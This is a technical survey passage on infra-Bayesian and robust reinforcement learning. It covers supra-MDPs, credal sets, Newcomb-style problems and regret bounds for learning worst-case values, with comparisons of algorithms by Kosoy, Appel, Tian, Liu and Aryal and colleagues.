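The formula for $W(\pi)$ fails for a general crisp causal law. In the two-branch example, which uses rewards, it would give the risky plan a guarantee of 0.2 instead of 0.5.

### Laws that need hidden states

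A supra-MDP's states can differ from the observations, as long as the agent can compute the current state from its history. Kosoy's sequence in which every other bit is zero needs only three states, which record whether the last bit was a forced zero, a free zero or a free one. After a forced zero, nature may choose any distribution over the two free states. After a free bit, the process returns to the forced-zero state with certainty.

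No such choice of states works for the two-branch law, even if each state records the whole history. The two branches are then different states with separate credal sets, so the model no longer links their success probabilities.

In a partially observed MDP, or POMDP, the agent's observations may not reveal the state. In ordinary probability theory, one can always replace a POMDP with a process whose state is the whole observed history, because each history and action determine a single distribution for the next observation. With a credal set, they determine only a set of distributions, and treating each history's set separately loses any links between the distributions at different histories.

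A partially observed supra-MDP can keep these links, and every crisp causal law can be written as one:

1. A state is a pair (e, h), where e is an environment compatible with the law and h is the history so far. An environment is compatible if $e^\pi$ lies in $\Lambda(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$.
2. Before the first step, nature picks any probability distribution over the compatible environments, with an empty history.
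3. After an action a, the environment e draws an observation o with probability $e(o\mid h,a)$. The new state has the same e, with a and o added to the history.
4. The agent sees o but not e.

The only uncertainty without probabilities is in nature's initial choice, and every later transition has a single distribution. In the two-branch example, nature chooses $\theta$ at the start and cannot change it after the agent enters a branch. Converting the law into a partially observed supra-MDP and then collecting the supra-MDP's copolicies recovers the original law.

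This construction needs very many states. With two actions, two observations and 20 steps, there are about 1.5 trillion histories, and each needs a separate state for every compatible environment, of which there may be infinitely many. Particular problems can often use far fewer states. The two-branch example has six observable situations: the start, the two branches, success, failure and the safe payment. Nature needs only $\theta=0.2$ and $\theta=0.8$, so 12 states are enough.

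Hidden states also make planning harder. Finding the best policy over a finite horizon is PSPACE-hard even for an ordinary POMDP, the special case in which nature has no choice. The construction shows that partially observed supra-MDPs can express any crisp causal law, but it is not a practical way to find the best policy under one.

### Merging states

Credal sets can also reduce the number of states. Suppose that in an ordinary MDP, some action leads to state y with probability 0.1 from state $x_1$ and 0.3 from state $x_2$. An agent that cannot or need not distinguish $x_1$ from $x_2$ can merge them into one state x, from which the action leads to y with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3.

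In general, let c map each original state to its merged state. For each original state in a merged state $\tilde s$, find the distribution over merged states that action a leads to. The credal set for $(\tilde s,a)$ is the closed convex hull of these distributions:

$$\tilde{\mathcal P}(\tilde s,a)=\overline{\mathrm{conv}}\,\{c_*P(\cdot\mid s,a):c(s)=\tilde s\},$$

where $c_*$ adds up the probabilities of original states that belong to the same merged state.

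Guarantees for the supra-MDP carry over to the full MDP because the full MDP behaves like one of its copolicies. Suppose the agent knows only the history of merged states and is now in x. If the process is in $x_2$ with probability q given this history, it moves to y with probability

$$0.1\,(1-q)+0.3\,q,$$

which always lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The value of q may depend on the whole history, which is why nature must have memory. A policy for the merged states therefore never has a higher expected loss in the full MDP than its worst case in the supra-MDP, as long as the merged states have the same losses. If their losses differ, the agent can use the highest one.

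Merging loses information about how the original states follow each other. Suppose the process alternates between $x_1$ and $x_2$ until it reaches $y$. Starting in $x_1$, it avoids $y$ for ten steps with probability $(0.9\times0.7)^5\approx 9.9\%$. In the supra-MDP, nature can set the probability of moving to $y$ to 0.3 at every step, which lowers this probability to $0.7^{10}\approx 2.8\%$.

The agent also can no longer act differently in $x_1$ and $x_2$. Suppose reaching y has a loss of 1, and a precaution with a loss of 0.2 prevents this. An agent that can distinguish the states takes the precaution only in $x_2$. An agent that uses the merged state plans for a probability of 0.3 and always takes the precaution, so in $x_1$ it incurs a loss of 0.2 instead of an expected 0.1.

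The credal set does preserve links between the probabilities of different destinations, which a separate interval for each destination would lose. Suppose the process can also reach another bad state z, with probability 0.5 from $x_1$ and 0.1 from $x_2$. The total probability of reaching a bad state is 0.6 from $x_1$ and 0.4 from $x_2$, so it is at most 0.6 in the credal set. Separate intervals would allow 0.3 for y and 0.5 for z at once, for a total of 0.8.

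### What infradistributions add

Infradistributions can express three things that a standard robust MDP cannot. The first is an offset for the branches that did not happen. This offset may depend on which member of the credal set nature picked, whereas a robust MDP's rewards depend only on what happens in the process.

Weighted mixtures of sets are useful when the agent is unsure which set is correct. Suppose one of two roads is under repair, and the driver does not know which. The jam probability is between 0.4 and 0.6 on that road and between 0.1 and 0.2 on the other (illustrative numbers). A rectangular set that covers both cases must allow a jam probability of 0.6 on either road. If the driver instead gives each case a weight of one half, the worst-case jam probability on either road, averaged over the two cases, is (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4. Over many trips, the driver can also learn which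 road is under repair. The driver cannot learn this with the rectangular set, because it allows the repairs to move between the roads from one trip to the next.

The third addition is outcomes that depend on the agent's policy. Aryal and colleagues note that robust MDPs typically assume the environment does not depend on the policy. Newcomb's problem breaks this assumption. The agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing \$1,000. The opaque box contains \$1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

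The agent is now maximizing its reward. If a rectangular set lets the opaque box be full or empty after either action, the worst case for both actions is an empty box. The robust planner therefore takes both boxes, because that guarantees \$1,000 and taking only the opaque box guarantees nothing. If the predictor is accurate, the planner gets \$1,000, when taking only the opaque box would have earned it \$1 million.

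The infra-Bayesian model of counterfactual mugging also works for Newcomb's problem. Nature chooses the predicted policy, which is part of the hidden state, but gains nothing if the agent contradicts the prediction. Nature therefore predicts correctly, and the agent takes only the opaque box. An equivalent model sends an agent that contradicts the prediction to Nirvana, an imaginary state with the highest possible reward. This turns the problem into a partially observed supra-MDP with ordinary probabilities.

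Newcomb's problem alone is weak evidence that planners need these tools. A planner would also take one box in an ordinary MDP where taking one box causes it to be full. This shortcut works because the prediction concerns the action the agent is about to take. It fails in counterfactual mugging, where the payment after tails depends on what the agent would have done after heads.

The infra-Bayesian model can also fail. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if it expects the agent to leave the \$1,000 behind when it sees a full box. Nature can predict that the agent would take both boxes, and then leave the second one empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it cannot contradict the prediction, and its worst case is an empty box whatever its policy. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the agent gets chances to contradict a wrong prediction.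 Over enough repetitions, leaving the \$1,000 behind when it sees a full box then becomes optimal.

### The three models compared

The table compares the standard version of each model.

| | Adversarial losses | State-action rectangular sets | General credal sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The loss function, between episodes | The next-state distribution, at every step | The whole environment |
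| What nature sees | Nothing that happens if oblivious, past episodes if adaptive | The policy, the history and the current action | The policy, and as much of the history as the set allows it to use |
| What links its choices | One loss function applies throughout an episode | Nothing | Any link that the set contains |
| Benchmark | Best single policy in hindsight | Worst-case value | Worst-case value, averaged over sets if they have weights |
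| Computability | Polynomial time per episode | Polynomial time for a fixed discount factor, if nature's problem at each pair is easy | Hard in general, because POMDPs are a special case |

Rectangular sets are a special case of general credal sets, but problems with adversarial losses use a different benchmark from both. A credal set could describe adversarial losses if nature chose each loss along with the next state, but every policy would then have the same worst case, in which every loss is 1.

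## Learning to achieve the worst-case value

A learner that does not know the uncertainty set may have only a list of hypotheses about nature's options. It must learn which hypotheses hold while nature is already acting against it.

Appel and Kosoy describe this problem as a game of T rounds, in rewards. In each round the learner chooses an action $a$, sees an outcome $o$ and receives a reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. The action may be a policy for a whole episode and the outcome the resulting trajectory, so the description covers episodic reinforcement learning as well as bandits. A hypothesis M assigns a credal set $M(a)$ to each action. It is true if nature draws every outcome from some distribution in $M(a)$. Nature may pick a different distribution in each round, depending on everything that has happened. If $f_M(a)$ is the lowest expected reward that $M(a)$ allows, the learner's regret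 against a true hypothesis M is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(M)=T\max_a f_M(a)-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(a_t,o_t)\Big].$$

This is worst-case-value regret, except that the learner does not know M.

### Several hypotheses can be true

Suppose a safe action always earns 0.5, and a risky action earns 1 with a probability that nature varies between 0.7 and 0.9, and otherwise earns 0. Three hypotheses place this probability between 0.2 and 1, between 0.6 and 1, and between 0.7 and 0.9. All three are true, and their worst-case values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A learner with sublinear regret against every true hypothesis must therefore average at least 0.7 per round in the long run, the highest of these values. Always taking the safe action would earn too little, even though that action has the best worst case under the first hypothesis.

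If nature later lowers the probability to 0.6, the narrowest hypothesis becomes false and the standard for the whole run falls to 0.6, so the learner does not have to foresee the change.

The standard applies to each hypothesis separately. Suppose an action pays 1 on outcomes x and y and nothing on z. One hypothesis gives x a probability of at least 0.4, and another gives y a probability of at least 0.4. Each guarantees an expected payoff of only 0.4, although together they guarantee 0.8. The learner has to reach 0.8 only if its class also contains the hypothesis that both bounds hold.

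### V-OL

Tian and colleagues study a game with states in which the learner and an opponent act simultaneously. The learner sees the states and its own rewards, but not the opponent's actions. It therefore can't learn the game's transition function even from unlimited data, so it can't estimate the game first and then solve it.

Their algorithm, V-OL, never estimates the game. At each state it keeps a bandit algorithm that picks the action and an optimistic estimate V(s) of the worst-case value, which starts at H. Suppose the learner visits s for the t-th time, receives reward r and moves to $s'$. It then updates

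$$V(s)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,V(s)+\alpha_t\big(r+V(s')+\beta_t\big),$$

where $\beta_t$ is an exploration bonus. The bandit algorithm uses exponential weights, with $H-r-V(s')$ as the loss of the chosen action, divided by slightly more than the probability of choosing it.

The estimates stay optimistic because the bandit algorithm does nearly as well as any fixed mixture of actions against any sequence of opponents' choices. One such mixture guarantees the worst-case value of the state, and the bonus makes up the algorithm's small shortfall relative to it. By induction backwards from the last layer, V(s) is therefore at least the worst-case value in every state s, with high probability.

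But V(s) averages past results, so it can remain too high after the opponent starts to play better. V-OL limits this by giving more weight to recent visits, with

$$\alpha_t=\frac{GH+1}{GH+t},\qquad G\ge1.$$

If GH = 20, for example, the last 100 of 2,000 visits carry most of the weight. A larger G reduces the lag but leaves fewer effective samples. With states spread evenly over the layers, and leaving out logarithms and a term that does not grow with T, the regret is of order

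$$\sqrt{GH^4SAT}+\frac{HT}{G}.$$

An earlier version of the algorithm, designed for self-play, has G = 1. The second term is then HT, so the bound guarantees nothing. The best G gives regret of order $H^{5/3}(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With H = 10, S = 100, A = 4 and a million episodes, the best G is about 2.9.

V-OL runs in polynomial time, and its regret bound does not depend on how many actions the opponent has. Ten opponents with four actions each have over a million joint actions, but the learner can treat them as one opponent without increasing the bound. Regret is then measured against the value the learner could guarantee if all ten colluded. The bound also applies to robust MDPs in which nature sees the learner's action before moving, because nature's move can be written as a list with a reply to each possible action, and the number of such lists does not affect the bound.

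### Imprecise bandits

The bound for V-OL still grows with the number of the learner's actions. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy 2025, a shorter version of a 2024 thesis with the same title) allows infinitely many actions but no states. The hypotheses instead have a linear structure. Each hypothesis is a vector $\theta$ with Z coordinates, and it assigns to every action the set of outcome distributions whose mean satisfies W linear equations, with coefficients that depend on the action and on $\theta$.

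In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets the durations of its traffic lights each day. The expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema is constant but unknown. The split between the two may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves. A third road crosses the routes to both places, and its expected traffic is also constant. This problem fits neither an ordinary stochastic bandit, because the split changes unpredictably, nor an adversarial linear bandit, because drivers may abruptly change their behavior when a light's duration passes some threshold.

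If a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 60, a driver meets a red light one third of the time and then waits 15 seconds on average, so the overall average wait is 5 seconds. If the beach and cinema crossings have different waits, in the worst case everyone goes to the slower one. By symmetry, an optimal robust setting gives both crossings the same durations, so the division of trips no longer affects the total wait. The city still has to learn the two constants to choose those durations.

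Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, picks the hypothesis with the highest worst-case value among those still plausible and repeatedly plays its best action. If the average outcome is consistent with this hypothesis, the learner earns roughly the value it guarantees, even if the hypothesis is false. That value is at least as high as the true hypothesis's value. If the average outcome contradicts the hypothesis, the learner discards it along with others that fit badly. The learner discards hypotheses only when the data can shrink the plausible set substantially, so this happens only about $Z^2$ times, up to logarithmic factors.

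With finitely many possible outcomes, the regret is at most of order

$$Z^2\Big(\frac1{\sin}+1\Big)R\,\sqrt{WT},$$

again without logarithms. Two of these quantities have no counterpart in ordinary linear bandits. The sine measures how steeply the credal sets meet the boundary of the space of distributions, and R is a kind of condition number for the equations. Kosoy proves that a bound proportional to $\sqrt T$ must depend on both in some form. They are harmless in many natural cases. If each hypothesis fixes some conditional probabilities in a sequence of n events and leaves the others free, the sine is 1 and R is at most 4n.

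The restriction to equations also matters, because low-dimensional families of inequalities can be much harder to learn than families of equations. Kosoy considers hypotheses that place the average outcome on one side of an unknown plane in a D-dimensional ball. For these hypotheses, the worst-case regret is at least of order $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, or about $T^{0.89}$ for D = 20.

### Measuring error in one direction

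Appel and Kosoy's theory covers both bandits and robust MDPs. It extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which Foster and coauthors developed for hypotheses that assign a single distribution to each action. The learner estimates what each action will do, then chooses actions that either earn high reward or help distinguish the hypotheses.

With sets, the usual distance between an estimate and a hypothesis is misleading. If the estimate gives an action a success probability of 0.8, it does not contradict the hypothesis that the probability lies between 0.6 and 1. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure the distance from one set to another in one direction only:

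$$D(\Psi\to\Phi)=\max_{\mu\in\Psi}\ \min_{\nu\in\Phi}D(\mu,\nu).$$

It is zero whenever $\Psi$ lies inside $\Phi$. D is the Hellinger distance, whose square for two success probabilities p and q is $1-\sqrt{pq}-\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}$. The squared distance from the estimate 0.8 to the interval $[0.6, 1]$ is zero, and the squared distance from 0.8 to $[0.9, 1]$ is about 0.010. In the opposite direction, the squared distance from $[0.6, 1]$ to the single value 0.8 is about 0.106.

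### The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient

Let $\hat M$ be the current estimate, with one distribution for each action, and let p be the probabilities with which the learner chooses its actions. An imagined opponent spreads a total weight of at most 1 over the hypotheses. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\hat M)=\min_p\max_\mu\Big\{\mathbb E_{M\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\big[\max_{a'}f_M(a')-f_{\hat M}(a)\big]\ :\ \mathbb E_{M\sim\mu,\,a\sim p}\big[D^2(\hat M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\},$$

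where an expectation over $\mu$ is a weighted sum even if the weights total less than 1. The first expression is the regret if the estimate predicts rewards correctly. The constraint limits how much the learner's actions could reveal about the hypotheses in play. If a hypothesis has squared distance $2\varepsilon^2$ under the chosen actions, the opponent can give it a weight of at most one half, so only half of its regret counts.

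Return to the safe action that earns 0.5, and suppose the learner estimates that the risky action succeeds with probability 0.4. One hypothesis allows any probability, and the other puts it between 0.7 and 1. If the learner takes the risky action with probability q, it expects to give up 0.1q. Its regret against the second hypothesis would be 0.2 + 0.1q, and the squared distance from that hypothesis is about 0.047q. With $\varepsilon^2=0.0004$, the opponent can put a weight of about 0.0086/q on it, so the learner minimizes

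$$0.1q+0.2\times\frac{0.0086}{q}.$$

The best q is about 0.13, and the coefficient is about 0.026. The learner tries the risky action on about 13% of rounds because the second hypothesis would be valuable if true.

A version with a hard cutoff, as in the classical theory, would ignore the second hypothesis as soon as its squared distance exceeded $\varepsilon^2$. The learner could exceed this cutoff with q just above 0.0086, exploring on less than 1% of rounds, and would then have no guarantee against the ignored hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy introduced the fuzzy version because they could not prove a regret bound for such hypotheses with the hard cutoff.

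### A prediction market with a pessimistic bettor

The estimates come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some wealth, who bets against the market's forecast when that forecast falls outside the hypothesis's credal set. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. No bettor can reliably profit, because their wealth would eventually exceed the total.

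Suppose the forecast is 0.8 and a hypothesis puts the success probability between 0.9 and 1. The closest member of its set is 0.9. The rules multiply this bettor's wealth by

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9}{0.8}}+0.010\approx1.071\ \text{ after a success,}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.1}{0.2}}+0.010\approx0.717\ \text{ after a failure.}$$

If the forecast is right, the bet is fair: 0.8 × 1.071 + 0.2 × 0.717 = 1. If the true probability is 0.9, the bettor gains about 3.5% on average. The forecasts therefore cannot keep contradicting a true hypothesis. With a finite class of $|\mathcal H|$ hypotheses, the total squared error against any true one is at most

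$$\beta=\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, however many rounds there are. For a thousand hypotheses and $\delta=0.01$, this is about 12.

Forecasts can be too optimistic even when their one-sided error is small. Appel and Kosoy give an example in which a true hypothesis implies a reward of at least 0.7, the actual reward is always 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis but overestimates the reward by 0.1 in every round. An average of past outcomes can also be too high if nature makes later outcomes worse, because the average lags behind the change. V-OL has to control this lag.

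The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor, who always bets that the reward will be lower than forecast. This bettor's wealth is multiplied by

$$1+\kappa\,(\text{forecast reward}-\text{actual reward}),$$

where $\kappa$ is about $\sqrt{\ln2/T}$. A persistent overestimate would make the pessimist rich, so the total overestimate is at most

$$\alpha=\sqrt T\,\Big(2\sqrt{\ln2}+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\Big).$$

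With 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.01$, this is about 470, or 0.047 per round.

For an infinite hypothesis class, the algorithm uses a finite number of representative hypotheses and slightly widens each one's credal sets. If a hypothesis close to a representative is true, the widened representative is also true, so the algorithm can use the same market.

### The general bound and robust MDPs

In each round, the learner takes the market's estimate, solves the minimization for p, and draws an action. It drops any hypothesis whose accumulated squared error exceeds $\beta$. With $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}$ and $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ now standing for the coefficient at the worst possible estimate, the regret against every true hypothesis is at most

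$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta.$$

The last term covers the rare cases where the market's guarantees fail, and setting $\delta=1/\sqrt T$ keeps it small. If the coefficient is at most $c\,\varepsilon$, the first term is at most $2c\sqrt{\beta T}$, so the regret grows like $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors.

Appel and Kosoy also prove a converse. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm has regret of order $T^q$ for any $q$ below 1. The upper and lower bounds on regret have different rates, though. When the coefficient shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the upper bound is of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring the estimation terms, and the lower bound is of order $\sqrt T$.

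For linear bandits, the theory improves Kosoy's factor of $Z^2$ to $Z$, which matches the known dependence for ordinary linear bandits. For robust MDPs, the hypothesis class is infinite-dimensional because every state-action pair can have any credal set. Appel and Kosoy replace each robust MDP with a simpler hypothesis that recommends one action at each state and step. It assumes only that, for that action, the expected reward plus a fixed function of the next state is at least some constant. The function can be the worst-case value of the next state, and the constant can be the worst-case value of the current state. The simpler hypothesis then guarantees the same value as the original and is true whenever the original is.

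The resulting regret is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, where S is the number of states available at each step. In the layered form, where S counts a separate copy of each state for each step, the same bound is $\sqrt{S^3AT/H}$. The bound assumes rewards on a smaller scale than V-OL's. Nature must have a way to behave that keeps the expected reward from any point to the end of the episode at or below 1, whatever the learner does. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, dividing the rewards by H meets this condition, and the regret in the original units is H times larger.

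The algorithm is not practical. Appel and Kosoy give no efficient way to run it for robust MDPs, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T$ times a polynomial in H, S and A. Such an algorithm exists if the learner can see the opponent's actions, but Appel and Kosoy consider this assumption unnatural when the opponent represents an unpredictable environment.

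### A stronger benchmark for simultaneous play

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, return to V-OL's setting, in which the opponent's actions are hidden and both players move at once. They use losses, so the learner now minimizes. Their benchmark, the empirical Nash value, depends on what the opponent actually did. If $\nu_t(\cdot\mid s)$ is the opponent's distribution over actions at s in episode t, then

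$$V^{\rm emp}(s)=\min_x\ \max_{\nu\in\{\nu_1(\cdot\mid s),\dots,\nu_T(\cdot\mid s)\}}\ \sum_{a,b}x(a)\,\nu(b)\Big[\ell(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V^{\rm emp}(s')\Big].$$

The ordinary worst-case value takes the maximum over everything the opponent could have done, so it is never lower than the empirical worst-case value. If the opponent uses the same policy in every episode, the empirical value is the loss of the best reply to that policy, and regret against it is hindsight regret. When the opponent changes policies, regret against the empirical value avoids the hardness of hindsight regret because the maximum in the empirical value may combine the opponent's behavior from different episodes at different states.

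In the coin game, the loss is 1 for a wrong bet and 0 for a right one. The table compares the standards when nature uses each of two coins in half of the episodes. The last column gives Appel and Kosoy's standard, the value of the smallest robust MDP that is true.

| Probabilities of heads | Best fixed bet in hindsight | Empirical Nash value | Turn-based value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
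| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the turn-based standard lets nature choose the coin after seeing the bet. A learner that lost 90% of its bets would have no regret by that standard, but a regret of 0.4 per episode against the empirical Nash value. Appel and Kosoy's bound therefore does not imply Liu and colleagues' bound, even though Appel and Kosoy allow a more powerful adversary. Adding every mixture of bets as an action, as in a supra-MDP, would remove the difference but make their bound infinite.

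The empirical benchmark is sensitive to rare behavior. If nature uses the 0.1 coin in one episode and the 0.9 coin in all the others, the empirical Nash value is still 0.5, even though always betting on heads would lose only about 0.1 per episode.

### Why the earlier method stops at T^(2/3)

The benchmark comes from an earlier 2026 algorithm, epoch V-learning, which is similar to V-OL but restarts its local bandits at the end of each epoch. Each epoch is about $1+\eta$ times as long as the last. The algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt T$ against a fixed opponent and $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case. Liu and colleagues prove that the algorithm cannot improve on the $T^{2/3}$ rate for any fixed $\eta$ up to 1/2. For each such $\eta$, they construct a two-step game with an opponent that changes its policy at most once, in which the algorithm's expected regret is at least $T^{2/3}/192$.

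If $\eta$ is at most $T^{-1/3}$, each epoch has at most $4T^{2/3}$ visits. The learner has three actions, one of which is worse than the others by $1/(48T^{1/3})$. The learner cannot detect so small a difference within one epoch, and each restart erases what it has found, so it takes the bad action at least about a quarter of the time.

If $\eta$ is larger, the first-step bandit reacts too late when losses change. For example, a second-step state may have loss 0 at first and loss 1 from some episode on. The first-step bandit receives the old estimate until the epoch ends, so it keeps choosing the action that leads to that state.

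A running average has the same problem. Suppose the loss is 0 for 990,000 episodes and 1 for the next 10,000. The average never exceeds 0.01, so the estimates over the last 10,000 episodes add up to at most 100, while the true loss is 10,000. The lower bound covers only epoch V-learning with a fixed $\eta$, so it does not show that every efficient algorithm has this weakness.

### Reaching √T at exponential cost

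The new algorithm avoids the lag by considering many candidate tables at once, each predicting the remaining loss at every state. The learner keeps one weight for each candidate and an action distribution for each candidate at each state. After an episode, it compares each candidate's prediction at a visited state with the observed loss plus the candidate's prediction for the next state. If the prediction was too low, the learner lowers the candidate's weight.

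The learner chooses actions by mixing the candidates' action distributions, with mixing weights that may differ from state to state. Putting all the weight on the candidate with the lowest prediction would keep the feedback from understating the learner's true loss. But that candidate may have a tiny overall weight, which makes its loss estimates very noisy. The algorithm therefore chooses the mixing weights that minimize the combined harm from understatement and noise under the worst possible transitions.

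With high probability, the regret is of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is the first worst-case bound of order $\sqrt T$ for the problem, and its dependence on $T$ and $A$ is optimal. The lower bound for fixed transitions, $H\sqrt{SAT}$, also applies here and is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$.

The table compares the bounds using rewards or losses of up to 1 per step, H = 10, S = 100 in the layered form and A = 4. It omits constants and logarithms. The trivial bound HT is 10 million for a million episodes and 10 billion for a billion episodes.

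| Algorithm | Regret | A million episodes | A billion episodes | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | $H^{5/3}(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 3.4 million | 340 million | Polynomial |
| Appel and Kosoy | $\sqrt{HS^3AT}$ | 6.3 million | 200 million | No efficient algorithm |
| Liu and colleagues | $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AT}$ | 6.3 million | 200 million | Exponential in S |

The last two bounds are equal here only because $S = H^2$. V-OL has the smallest bound until about 40 million episodes. It is also the only one of the three that a computer could run at this size, since the grid of candidates for a million episodes has up to about $10^{700}$ tables.

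### Experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent and compared it with Bayesian ones. Their tasks have no states, only repeated choices with a few possible outcomes. As a check, they gave both kinds of agent the same hypotheses with ordinary prior weights and no credal sets, and the agents behaved identically.

In one task, each of two arms gives a reward of 1 with a probability that may change every round. This probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. Its expected reward is at most 0.3 per round below the better arm's, while a Bayesian agent that always takes the first arm can fall 0.5 below. But each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme case. Aryal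 and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would also take the second arm.

A more informative task has a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of giving −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky, whereas the Bayesian agents start with a prior. Some Bayesian agents choose greedily, and others use Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the current beliefs and acts on it. Regret is measured against the best policy for the true world.

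| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risky | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
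| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent whose prior is badly wrong, but no better than a greedy Bayesian agent whose prior is right. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is 39.6, about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. An agent would lose that much by taking the worse arm 99 times, so the infra-Bayesian agent hardly used the better arm.

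The wrong prior also has to be extreme. The reported regrets imply that the trap has a 1% chance of going off, so taking the better arm loses an agent 9.6 on average in a risky world and gains it 0.4 in a safe one. Once a greedy Bayesian knows which arm is better, it avoids that arm if it assigns a probability above 4% to being in a risky world. A Bayesian that started with even odds would therefore have been cautious too.

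Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem with \$1 in the transparent box, \$10 or nothing in the opaque one, and a predictor whose accuracy ranges from 50% to 100%. The agent takes only the opaque box when the accuracy is above 55%, which is optimal, and takes both when it is lower. But the agent knows the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it has nothing to learn and no worst case to consider. Any agent that calculates the expected reward of each policy, including the policy's effect on the prediction, would do the same. An agent using causal decision theory treats the prediction as fixed and takes both boxes.

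*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* claims more in its title than these results support. The results show an advantage over Bayesian agents with unfavorable priors in small problems without states. The comparison doesn't include a robust MDP method or an adversarial bandit algorithm, and either would have been a stronger test of worst-case performance. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret bounds remain linear.
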